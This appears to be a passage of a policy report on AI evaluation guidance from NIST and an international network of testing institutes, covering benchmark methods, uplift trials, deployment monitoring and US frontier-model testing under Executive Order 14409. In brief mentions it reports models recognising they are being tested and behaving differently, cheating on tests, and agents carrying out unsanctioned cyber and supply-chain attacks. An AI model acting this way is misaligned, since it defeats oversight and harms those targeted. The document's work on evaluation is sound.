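Eighteen civil society groups argued in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that an evaluator could follow the whole draft and still miss discrimination. The Alliance had used the draft's approach to test for racial bias in language models that recommended homes to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the beginning, when the evaluator chooses what to measure, and that the center gave no explicit advice on civil rights for that step.

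The groups wanted tests of whether a model treats identical requests differently because of a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic, and whether its results disadvantage some groups of people. They also wanted NIST to develop benchmarks for housing, lending, jobs and other areas where mistakes can seriously harm people. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, listed the lack of guidance on these tests as the main concern.

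In 2020 Congress told NIST to support standards for bias testing, which gives the request a legal basis. But NIST has also been told to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, so it seems unlikely to add much of this soon. It could more easily adopt the Alliance's practical advice. In the housing test, staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented details and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance also warned that an evaluation can stop working when a company withdraws the model used as the judge.

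The Box Commons asked for advice on how often to repeat a test, since a model can change after an update. It also asked for guidance on using results to certify a system, and for reports that insurers and other readers without technical training could use.

No final version addressing these comments appears to have been published as of early December 2026. NIST's news page for the center lists none, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits the January draft. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the initial public draft. Eight months without a final version is not long enough to conclude that the center has dropped the work. A final version of AI 800-2 might have a different number, since NIST gave its November draft on uplift studies a number from a new series.

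AI 800-3 already covers one of the Princeton researchers' requests, which was that evaluators separate variation within a task from variation between tasks. NIST had published a method for this six weeks before the researchers sent their comment. But AI 800-3 is a statistical report that many evaluators may never read, and the researchers wanted the advice in the practical guide.

### What the guidance leaves out

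Neither document gives a score at which a model becomes dangerous. An evaluator could follow all the advice, find that a model scores 32% on a hacking benchmark with a standard error of 2 points, and still not know whether its developer should release it. The National Fair Housing Alliance raised a similar problem when it asked NIST to recommend what to do if a test finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

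There are good reasons to leave thresholds out of a guide to measurement. The same score can be harmless for a company's internal tool but alarming for a model anyone can download. The people who bear the risk should also have some say in where the limit is set.

NIST's advice on acting on test results is in AI 800-1, the stalled misuse guidance. AI 800-2 cites that guidance, so the center hasn't disowned it. But the center has moved ahead with telling companies how to measure a risk, while its advice on delaying a release remains stalled.

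Statistics can make one of the missing decisions easier to see, but they can't fill this gap. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards to any model whose generalized accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge exceeds 50%. Its new model scores 47%, with a standard error of 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 51%. The company could say the model is below the limit, or a regulator could say the company hasn't ruled out a breach. Someone has to decide in advance whether such a result counts as below the limit, and NIST hasn't suggested who should make that decision.

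## The practices agreed by the international network of institutes

In July 2026 an international network of government testing bodies, including the UK institute and the US center, finished a shared guide to automated evaluation, a counterpart to the US draft on benchmark tests. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

### How the network lost the word "safety"

The network's ten members are the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network grew out of a statement that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany were also potential members, but that September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

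The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. In their mission statement, they described themselves as technical organizations that "aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They planned to work together on research, testing and guidance (including shared ways of interpreting test results), and on involving other countries.

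By then they had already run a joint test, before the network took its present name. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented things when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The test was meant to begin "to clarify best practices" for international testing, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

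The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development, which doesn't explain why the new name omits "safety". MLex immediately reported the omission in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States had removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year.

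### What the members agreed in February 2026

On February 13, 2026, the network published eight points of agreement from the San Diego talks. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they amount to this advice:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
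4. Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
5. Report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation it involved.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
7. Give the uncertainty in the results, and make the test resemble real use.
8. Consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in them.

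Few evaluators would object to any of these practices, so the five questions the members left open are more informative. One was whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants in the talks pointed out that an evaluation doesn't always measure risk, since it may just compare models on a public benchmark. That is true, but leaving the question open is notable because the network had called risk assessment "core" to its mission a year earlier.

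Individual members have since suggested answers to the other four questions, in posts that the AI Security Institute summarized in July:

| Open question | Member | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators prioritize? | France | Start from the decision the test will inform, and try quick tests first |
| What should they share? | Canada | As much as possible, except dangerous material, attack methods and questions that models could train on |
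| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada | Flexible enough to cover very different evaluations |
| How should they test whole systems? | Singapore | Reproduce the real setting, including its tools, filters and users |

The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, has the most practical advice. It recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and keep back a large part of any test set, so that they can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the published and private questions. It also mentions a companion post on risks by the EU's AI Office. The British summary doesn't mention that companion post.

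### The July guide

The *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organizations developed. It assumes that they will use existing benchmarks. Much of its advice on objectives matches the US draft, but it also warns that evaluators who want to automate scoring may drift toward testing abilities that are easy to score. For example, someone who sets out to test medical advice could end up counting multiple-choice answers. The network's members recommend checking automatic scores against human judgments on a sample.

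The members distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator scores them. They say scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. This partly resolves the conflict in the US draft between keeping results comparable and drawing out each model's abilities. By this standard, the US center could fairly give GLM-5.2 its developer's own mathematics prompt, provided it graded every model's answers the same way.

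**Elicitation.** The most detailed practice is to split the test questions three ways. Evaluators first explore with two to five questions, reading the model's answers closely. They then try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score and don't look at them until they finish tuning. The members call failing to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

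Suppose an evaluator tries 30 prompts once each on the hypothetical 200-question benchmark described earlier, where the model's true accuracy is 70% and luck gives each run a standard error of 2.7 points. Even if all the prompts are equally good, the best of the 30 scores will on average be about 5.5 points too high by luck alone. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes this error.

However, splitting the benchmark makes the final score less precise. If only 50 of the 200 questions are left for the final test, the standard error for the wider class of questions rises from 3.2 points to about 6.5. The result is also harder to compare with other people's scores on the full benchmark. The members concede that their percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark may do better to tune less and keep more questions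 for the final test.

Evaluators should also record which company's servers ran the model. The same open-weight model can have different abilities depending on which company hosts it, for example because one company stores its parameters less precisely to save money.

**Code.** The network's members recommend that evaluators give each version of a test a number, such as 1.0.0, changing the first digit for a significant design change and the last for a bug fix. Anyone who later finds a fault in the scoring program can then tell which results it affected. The members also recommend building the test from separate, replaceable parts and documenting its known limitations.

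**Running and tracking.** Evaluators start with small runs to catch faults cheaply. They keep full logs of the model's work and, if another model grades it, of the grader's work too, so they can tell whether a low score came from a bad answer or a bad grade. They also record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final.

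**Debugging.** The members expect evaluators to look for faults throughout the test. Besides cheating, the members discuss evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices may behave differently, so evaluators should report any sign of awareness they find in the transcript, though a lack of signs doesn't prove that the model was unaware.

A model may also run in a degraded state because of a software error or its provider's setup. To detect this, the members suggest comparing results on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores. But a handful of questions is too few, because a model that is working properly and normally gets 70% right will get three or fewer out of five right almost half the time. The US center's check on GLM-5.2, in which it reproduced two of the developer's published scores, is a better example to follow.

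Preregistration, which the members call best practice, appears only in the glossary and not in any of their steps. It means that evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they get access to the model.

### How the guide compares with the US draft

The members called NIST AI 800-2 the most notable of the documents they built on, and they refer readers to it at nearly every step. Their finished guide therefore depends on a text that the US center had published only as a draft.

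Both documents deal only with automated tests, and the network's is narrower. The US draft covers AI agents and the reporting of results. The network's members left out the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents, such as the design of the software around the model. They also excluded red-teaming, uplift studies, tests by subject experts, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

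These exclusions make sense for a first guide, since new evaluators usually start with automated question sets. But the guide leaves out tests of agents, which produced some of the most worrying recent results, including Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network and GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. The members plan to work on agents next.

The guide also has no practice for testing in different languages and cultures, although the members agreed in February that evaluators should consider both. The 2024 joint test included several languages.

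### What the members left undecided

The network's founders had wanted to go beyond method. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), they agreed that a risk assessment should lead to action, for example by comparing the risk with "tolerance levels or thresholds" that governments or companies could set in advance. Assessors should also consider the wider effects of many people adopting a system, and involve those it might harm. The members promised to build on these ideas, though each remained free to apply them in its own way.

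The network's February list and July guide don't mention the 2024 statement. Like the US draft, the guide doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Two institutes could follow it exactly, record the same score for a model on a test of dangerous biology questions, and still disagree about whether the model is too risky to release.

The members would find it hard to agree on a limit because their laws and policies differ. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Even there, deciding how much testing is enough is "not straightforward", according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The US center has instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Yet the July guide, which lists the United States among the network's members, has a footnote on the EU's code of practice,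 which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Shared methods could help companies comply with European rules that the US center may want to resist.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) comes closest to giving advice on limits. It acknowledges that there is no universal pass mark and offers two substitutes. Evaluators can name failures that they will never accept, however well the system does overall, such as a customer-service chatbot revealing another customer's records. For other failures, they can compare the system with its previous version, similar systems or human staff.

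This is sensible for a chatbot that sometimes invents a refund policy. It would be a poor way to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because small increases add up, which is also the weakness of marginal risk.

### British and American accounts of the same work

British officials presented the network's work as a way to build trust. When the network changed its name, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust in AI "a necessity". In February, the UK institute introduced the eight points by writing that "we need shared ways to understand these systems".

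NIST's announcement of the same list, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), said that the US center took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". The first phrase comes almost word for word from Trump's AI Action Plan, as quoted in R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The plan's section on international bodies is about countering Chinese influence, but China doesn't belong to this network.

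The list itself shows little sign of American values. Advice to report uncertainty or read transcripts would suit a Chinese laboratory as well as an American one, and the point about languages and cultures is advice to look beyond any one country. NIST's claim that the consensus reflected much of the center's existing work is better supported, since the July guide borrows so heavily from its draft. Both announcements of the list describe the network's focus as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. The American one never uses the word "safety", and the British one uses it only in the network's old name.

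The network's work has changed less than the removal of "safety" from its name suggests. The members had worked on testing methods from the start, and they have now produced a guide that evaluators can follow, which they had not done in 2024. They stopped working together on acceptable risk, where they had never got beyond a statement of principles. This report therefore classes the work on method as reframed and the work on risk as paused. The change probably happened because method was the part of the original program that all ten members could still support after the US government changed its policy. Some members continue to discuss safety under their own names, as the Canadian and Singaporean posts show.

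## US guidance on human studies, tests of systems in use and monitoring

The network's July guide and the US benchmark draft it draws on cover only tests that a program can score. Such tests can't show what people can do with a model's help, or what happens after a company deploys it. In 2026 NIST addressed these questions with a draft on uplift studies, a general framework for assessing AI systems, a testing program that keeps its data secret, and a report on monitoring. The US center wrote the uplift draft and most of the monitoring report.

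### How an uplift study works

On November 24, 2026, the center released the initial public draft of *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801). NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027. Two papers from earlier in 2026 by researchers outside NIST explain how uplift studies work. The method described below comes from those papers, and the practices in NIST's draft may differ.

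In the simplest kind of study, researchers give everyone the same task and randomly choose who may use the AI model. The others form the control group and use only existing tools, such as web search. If participants chose for themselves, those who used the model might also be more skilled or determined, and it would be hard to tell how much the model had helped. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. They also need an outcome measure, such as the number of people who finished the task correctly.

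*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by the research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run such studies or were running one. The experts discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomized controlled trials (RCTs). Six were mainly about biology, and seven were at least partly about the worst that an attacker could do with a model. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

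A trial of about the median size can leave a lot of doubt. In an example with invented numbers, a company wants to know whether its model helps novices with a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for one step in making a weapon. It recruits 100 people and assigns 50 to each of two groups. Both groups have web search, but only one has the model. A judge who doesn't know who used the model checks the results. Ten people succeed in the control group (20%) and 18 in the model group (36%).

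The estimated uplift is 16 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.088,

or 8.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33 points. The company could truthfully announce that it had found no statistically significant uplift. But the same results are compatible with a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 20% to more than half. Anyone using the study to judge danger should look at the upper end of the interval.

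*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for these trials. Under one of them, researchers should claim a new effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than once in 200 trials. In the invented example, chance would do so about 7 times in 100, which misses this threshold. To have an 80% chance of meeting it if the true uplift is 16 points, the company would need roughly 200 people in each group, nearly four times the median study.

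That threshold makes sense for a claim that a model helps office workers, where the main danger is hype. In a misuse study, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely. Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to emphasize the effect's size and confidence interval, which is the better advice for a safety study.

### When the model or the users change

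Paskov and colleagues considered only one of the nine challenges they identified to be specific to language models, that of making sure participants get the treatment the researchers planned. A developer may update the model, change its safety filters or alter its settings while the study is under way, whereas a pill in a medical trial usually stays the same from the first patient to the last.

Suppose the company in the example tests half of its model group in March and half in April, and adds a filter on biology questions in between. Twelve of 25 people succeed in March and six of 25 in April. The overall rate is still 36%, but neither version of the model had that success rate. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the version in advance, which is why the experts favored keeping snapshots of models. But the developer may have replaced that version by the time the results come out.

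Members of the control group can also secretly use AI, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. If 10 of the group's 50 members use a chatbot as good as the company's model, the group's expected success rate rises from 20% to about 23%, and the measured uplift shrinks from 16 points to 13. Researchers can monitor participants, but this gets harder as more everyday software includes AI.

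What the control group should have is also unclear. Comparing the model with web search shows everything it adds, while comparing it with last year's models shows only what is new. The comparison with older models has the same drawback as marginal risk in NIST's stalled misuse guidance. Experts in the RAND study wanted shared conventions for choosing a baseline, so that readers could at least compare studies.

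The public is also becoming more experienced with chatbots, and people who have used them for years will probably get more out of a model than beginners do. Researchers can train all the participants to the same level, but the result then applies to trained users. Participants also know whether they have the model, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and those without it may not try as hard. Participants who work near each other may share what they learn. Kelly and colleagues recommend matching the unit of random assignment to the way people interact, for instance by assigning whole teams or classes.

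Most of the studies discussed in the interviews recruited whoever was easiest to reach, through partner organizations, social media or direct invitations. This way of recruiting is a bigger problem for research on misuse than for research on office work. Results from volunteers in a biology department may be weak evidence about a terrorist group, whose members could be less skilled but have more money and time.

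Readers often can't judge these problems for themselves. The researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies, because of security or commercial secrecy, and published studies often leave out important details. Kelly and colleagues set out three levels of transparency: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, and having an independent party verify them. Each level builds on the one before, so if the levels are applied strictly, a study with data too dangerous to share could never get past disclosure, even if a trusted outsider had checked everything. Government institutes could help, because some of their staff can examine secret material.

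RAND's researchers approached 53 people for interviews, and 16 took part. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, though companies run some of the most important misuse studies. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they reflect experience with models that are now well behind the frontier.

Organizations use the word "uplift" in different ways. Kelly and colleagues found that RAND used it for any improvement in people's performance, the UK institute for help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI sometimes for differences between versions of a model. Paskov and colleagues called the term a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. A clear definition from NIST would help, even if evaluators ignored the rest of its advice.

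### A framework for any AI system

Most organizations that buy AI want to know whether a particular system works well enough for a particular job. NIST calls this kind of checking testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Most of these organizations will never run a trial with hundreds of people.

NIST started by releasing an outline for a formal standard on July 29, 2025, and took comments until September 12 to inform the first full draft, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025). The outline was part of Zero Drafts, a pilot project NIST had announced that March to speed up the writing of AI standards and involve more people in it.

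In the outline, NIST proposed a general framework to help people design suitable tests and said it didn't expect to recommend specific methods, because they were changing too quickly. Once standards bodies had the text, NIST would have no more influence over it than an ordinary contributor. In March 2026, NIST still listed a full draft among its next steps.

By August NIST had drafted a more practical document, NIST AI 200-2. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) introduced the draft and invited comments until October 6. The framework is a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. The announcement doesn't name the stages, but it names the parts of the finished assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. The organization tests its AI system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the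 organization wants to measure.

The announcement doesn't define these terms further. On a natural reading, a hospital considering software to draft discharge letters might hold one Event in which doctors use it on old cases and another in which testers give it incomplete records. A Tool could be a program that compares each letter with the patient's file. The Blocks might include the number of medicines missing from each letter and the minutes a doctor spends correcting it. The hospital would learn much more from this assessment than from the model's score on a medical exam.

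NIST intends the framework to work for anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. It asked for comments from people who write evaluation reports and people who read them, such as business managers and purchasing staff. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, thought the draft could help leaders who rely on checklists by changing how they think about evaluation.

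But because the framework is flexible, two hospitals that design their own assessments of the same software may measure different things and reach opposite conclusions, and a supplier could design an easy assessment for its own product. A checklist is cruder, but an outsider can see which items are missing. The framework will probably work better for an organization that wants to know whether a system is good enough than for one that has to prove it to somebody else.

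### Tests with withheld data

By contrast, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program uses common tests that NIST runs itself. The program fits the Action Plan's call for testbeds. NIST (2026) described itself as a neutral third party that can test models on data their developers have never seen.

Participants can supply either data or models. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset and a task, and learns how leading models perform on it without organizing a test. A model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't secret. Keeping the test data inside NIST's system also prevents contamination.

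The program opened in July 2026 with three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes. In each, the model receives text and an image and answers in text.

| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Spotting public safety emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

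Detection cost is useful when one kind of mistake is worse than another. In its usual form it is

cost = M × m × e + F × f × (1 − e),

where M and F are the costs of a missed emergency and a false alarm, m and f are how often the model makes each mistake, and e is the share of images that show an emergency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of images show one and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A model that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its cost is 50 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.5. A model that misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 5% of the other images is right only 95% of the time, yet its cost is about 0.1. A fire department would be much better off with the second model.

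The program is still very small. NIST launched it with results from a single example model and planned to accept "a very limited number" of additional tests and models in the first of four phases. NIST eventually wants the program to cover hundreds of datasets, tasks and subject areas. It also warns that a model's results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, because a small set of tasks may still be unrepresentative.

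Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Princeton researchers who commented on the benchmark draft found errors in a public benchmark's answer key, but outsiders can't look for such errors in data that NIST withholds. Participation is also voluntary, and NIST publishes the results with participants' names. A company that expects to do badly can stay away, so the leaderboard may make the field look better than it is.

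### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

A model that passes every test before release can still fail later, because users do unexpected things with it or its supplier changes it. In March 2026 the center published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, numbered NIST AI 800-4 (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Seven of its eight authors worked at the center and one at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

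The center gathered its material at three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and a third, for NIST's consortium, had 157 participants. Staff also took relevant passages from 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring:

| Kind of monitoring | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Organizations often lack correct answers to compare its output with |
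| Operation | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Mostly unhappy users answer feedback surveys |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it knows someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organizations don't look for breaches of their terms of service |
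| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread across thousands of people may not appear in any single report |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, and security less. They wanted to know, for example, how people's behavior changes after they have used a system for a while, and whether the users are doctors or children. Rao and colleagues suggested that researchers may have neglected these factors.

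Some obstacles affect every kind of monitoring. One is a lack of information. A developer often doesn't know how its business customers use its model, and an employer may not know that staff are using chatbots through personal accounts. Participants described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another is weak incentives, since monitoring costs money and companies have little reason to publicize what they find. One participant said customers would have to ask for monitoring before it made sense to build it.

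The work of monitoring is easy to underestimate. Suppose a public agency's chatbot gives correct answers 95% of the time, until an update by its supplier lowers this to 90%. (These numbers are also invented.) If staff check 50 answers a week, they should expect two or three errors before the update and five after it. But even without the update, they would find five or more errors in about one week in ten, so a single bad week proves little. If they check 400 answers a week, the expected number of errors rises from 20 to 40, which is hard to miss, but someone has to read all 400 and know which ones are right.

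AI 800-4 surveys the problems of monitoring and doesn't tell the agency whether that effort is worthwhile. The open questions include who should monitor a system, how often, and who should fix any faults found. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance. The center has since helped write practices for incidents involving highly capable agents, but NIST's list of AI news includes no general guide to monitoring from the center.

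The report is also a clear example of work that survived the center's conversion. All three workshops took place while the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and the report came out nine months after the change of name. It still covers large-scale impacts, even though none of Lutnick's six tasks dealt with AI's effects on society. It also keeps one participant's question about whether some groups suffer more harm than others. A footnote links "human flourishing" to Trump's Action Plan, which came out after the workshops, and this link may have made the category easier to keep.

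### Which part of NIST does what

| Work | Part of NIST | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| TEVV standards outline (July 2025) | Probably the Information Technology Laboratory | Full draft planned |
| AI 800-4, monitoring (March 2026) | The center, with one author from the laboratory | Finished |
| AITE (July 2026) | Technology Test and Evaluation Division | First phase |
| AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon (August 2026) | Probably the Information Technology Laboratory | Comments closed |
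| SP 2400-801, uplift (November 2026) | The center | Open for comment |

NIST didn't say in its announcement of the TEVV-Athlon draft which unit wrote it. The Information Technology Laboratory probably did, because it is responsible for the AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for this kind of testing. The laboratory also manages the set of evaluations that includes AITE, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

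This list could suggest that NIST moved its general work on reliability to other divisions and left security to the center. NIST's March 2026 briefing to its advisory committee offers some support for this. The laboratory's aims included changing how NIST measures the trustworthiness of AI systems, while two of the center's five focus areas were secure deployment and protection from adversaries. AITE's first tests also have little to do with weapons or hacking.

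But the laboratory was already doing this work, so it didn't need to take it from the center. Its risk framework, ARIA program and generative AI challenge are all older than the center's conversion. The center also still does general work. It wrote the guidance on benchmarks and statistics, it tests models' abilities in mathematics and software engineering, and only one of the six kinds of monitoring in AI 800-4 is about security.

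Other parts of NIST also work on AI security. On November 9, 2026, NIST's Cybersecurity and Privacy Program released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning systems and ways to limit the damage, with a focus on AI agents. The draft (NIST, 2026) lists evaluators among its intended readers and is open for comment until December 18. The program published the report on managing AI incidents a week earlier.

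The center concentrates on frontier models, whatever question it is studying, while the laboratory covers AI systems of every kind. The division is not strict, since much of AI 800-4 would also apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

The center may have moved closer to security during 2026. It published its general documents on benchmarks, statistics and monitoring between January and March, and its two guidance documents since then have been about incidents and uplift. But two documents are weak evidence of a policy change, and uplift studies can measure an office worker's productivity as well as an attacker's success. A staff shortage could also explain the change. By the time NIST published AI 800-4, four of its eight authors had left the agency.

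## Voluntary government testing of frontier models in the United States

The US center gets early access to American models through agreements that no law requires companies to sign. Following NIST's guidance does not give an evaluator access to a model. In June 2026 President Trump put other agencies in charge of a second testing process, and the White House has not made the rules for that process public.

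### The center's agreements

The center has made agreements with AI developers and with organizations that help it build tests:

| Partner | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release | Renegotiated by May 2026 |
| Scale AI | February 2025 | Joint research on new tests | Continued, first benchmark in October 2026 |
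| OpenMined | March 2026 | Research on tests that use confidential data or models | Added |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | May 2026 | Tests before and after release, other research | Added |

In 2024 NIST tied the first two agreements to Biden's executive order and to AI companies' promises to his White House, and it promised research "across a range of risk areas". By May 5, 2026, the center had renegotiated the agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST didn't say which terms had changed. The newer announcement is about national security and international competition, and Desmarais (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*, lists the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

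Developers often provide the center with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of then unreleased models. It had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to CNN. Most of the evaluations it has published since its conversion are of Chinese models, so outsiders know little about its findings on American ones. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

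### The dispute over who should test

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. CNN reported that the agency deleted the center's announcement a few days later at the request of the White House, which said the announcement would conflict with an order Trump was planning to sign. Officials also told the center to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

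Some officials wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to handle the testing. Others replied that only the center had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

Senior officials were already dealing with AI companies directly. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, the center's director held technical meetings with the company, Transformer reported. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access to its models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies will probably consider that requirement when deciding whether to volunteer for government testing.

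### What Executive Order 14409 requires and requests

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. Its binding instructions are all to government bodies:

| Body | Duty | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems, Department of War | Give priority to the cyber defense of their systems | July 2 |
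| CISA | Issue directives on defending civilian federal systems and expand access to defensive tools | July 2 |
| Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes | July 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | July 2 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cyber specialists | August 1 |
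| Treasury, NSA, CISA | Create a classified benchmarking process for cyber abilities and set a threshold | August 1 |
| Treasury, NSA, CISA | Design a voluntary framework with developers | August 1 |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking | None |

The last task due on August 1 concerns a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to a model that does, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

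A company finishing a model that is good at finding software flaws can't tell on its own whether the model is covered, because the threshold is classified, so it has to ask. Government testers run the classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners can then use it to find and fix their own flaws before the public gets it.

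The order sets no minimum, so "up to 30 days" could mean two days. It also gives the agencies no power to delay a release if they find something alarming. Biden's order required companies to report their test results but not to hand over their models. Trump asks for the models themselves but doesn't require companies to do anything.

The benchmarking process covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The center could still test such a model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service saw other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

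NIST is only one of the bodies that the three lead agencies must consult, and the order doesn't mention the center. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask "whether the center's role is being reduced or simply redefined". In reply, a White House spokesperson called the work "a whole-of-government effort", according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

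CISA, one of the agencies Trump chose, is in poor shape. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House also wanted to cut the agency's budget by a further $700 million. The order provides no new money for any of these tasks.

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported later in June that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on July 17, so the pause either was short or didn't apply to Chinese models.

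### The unpublished framework

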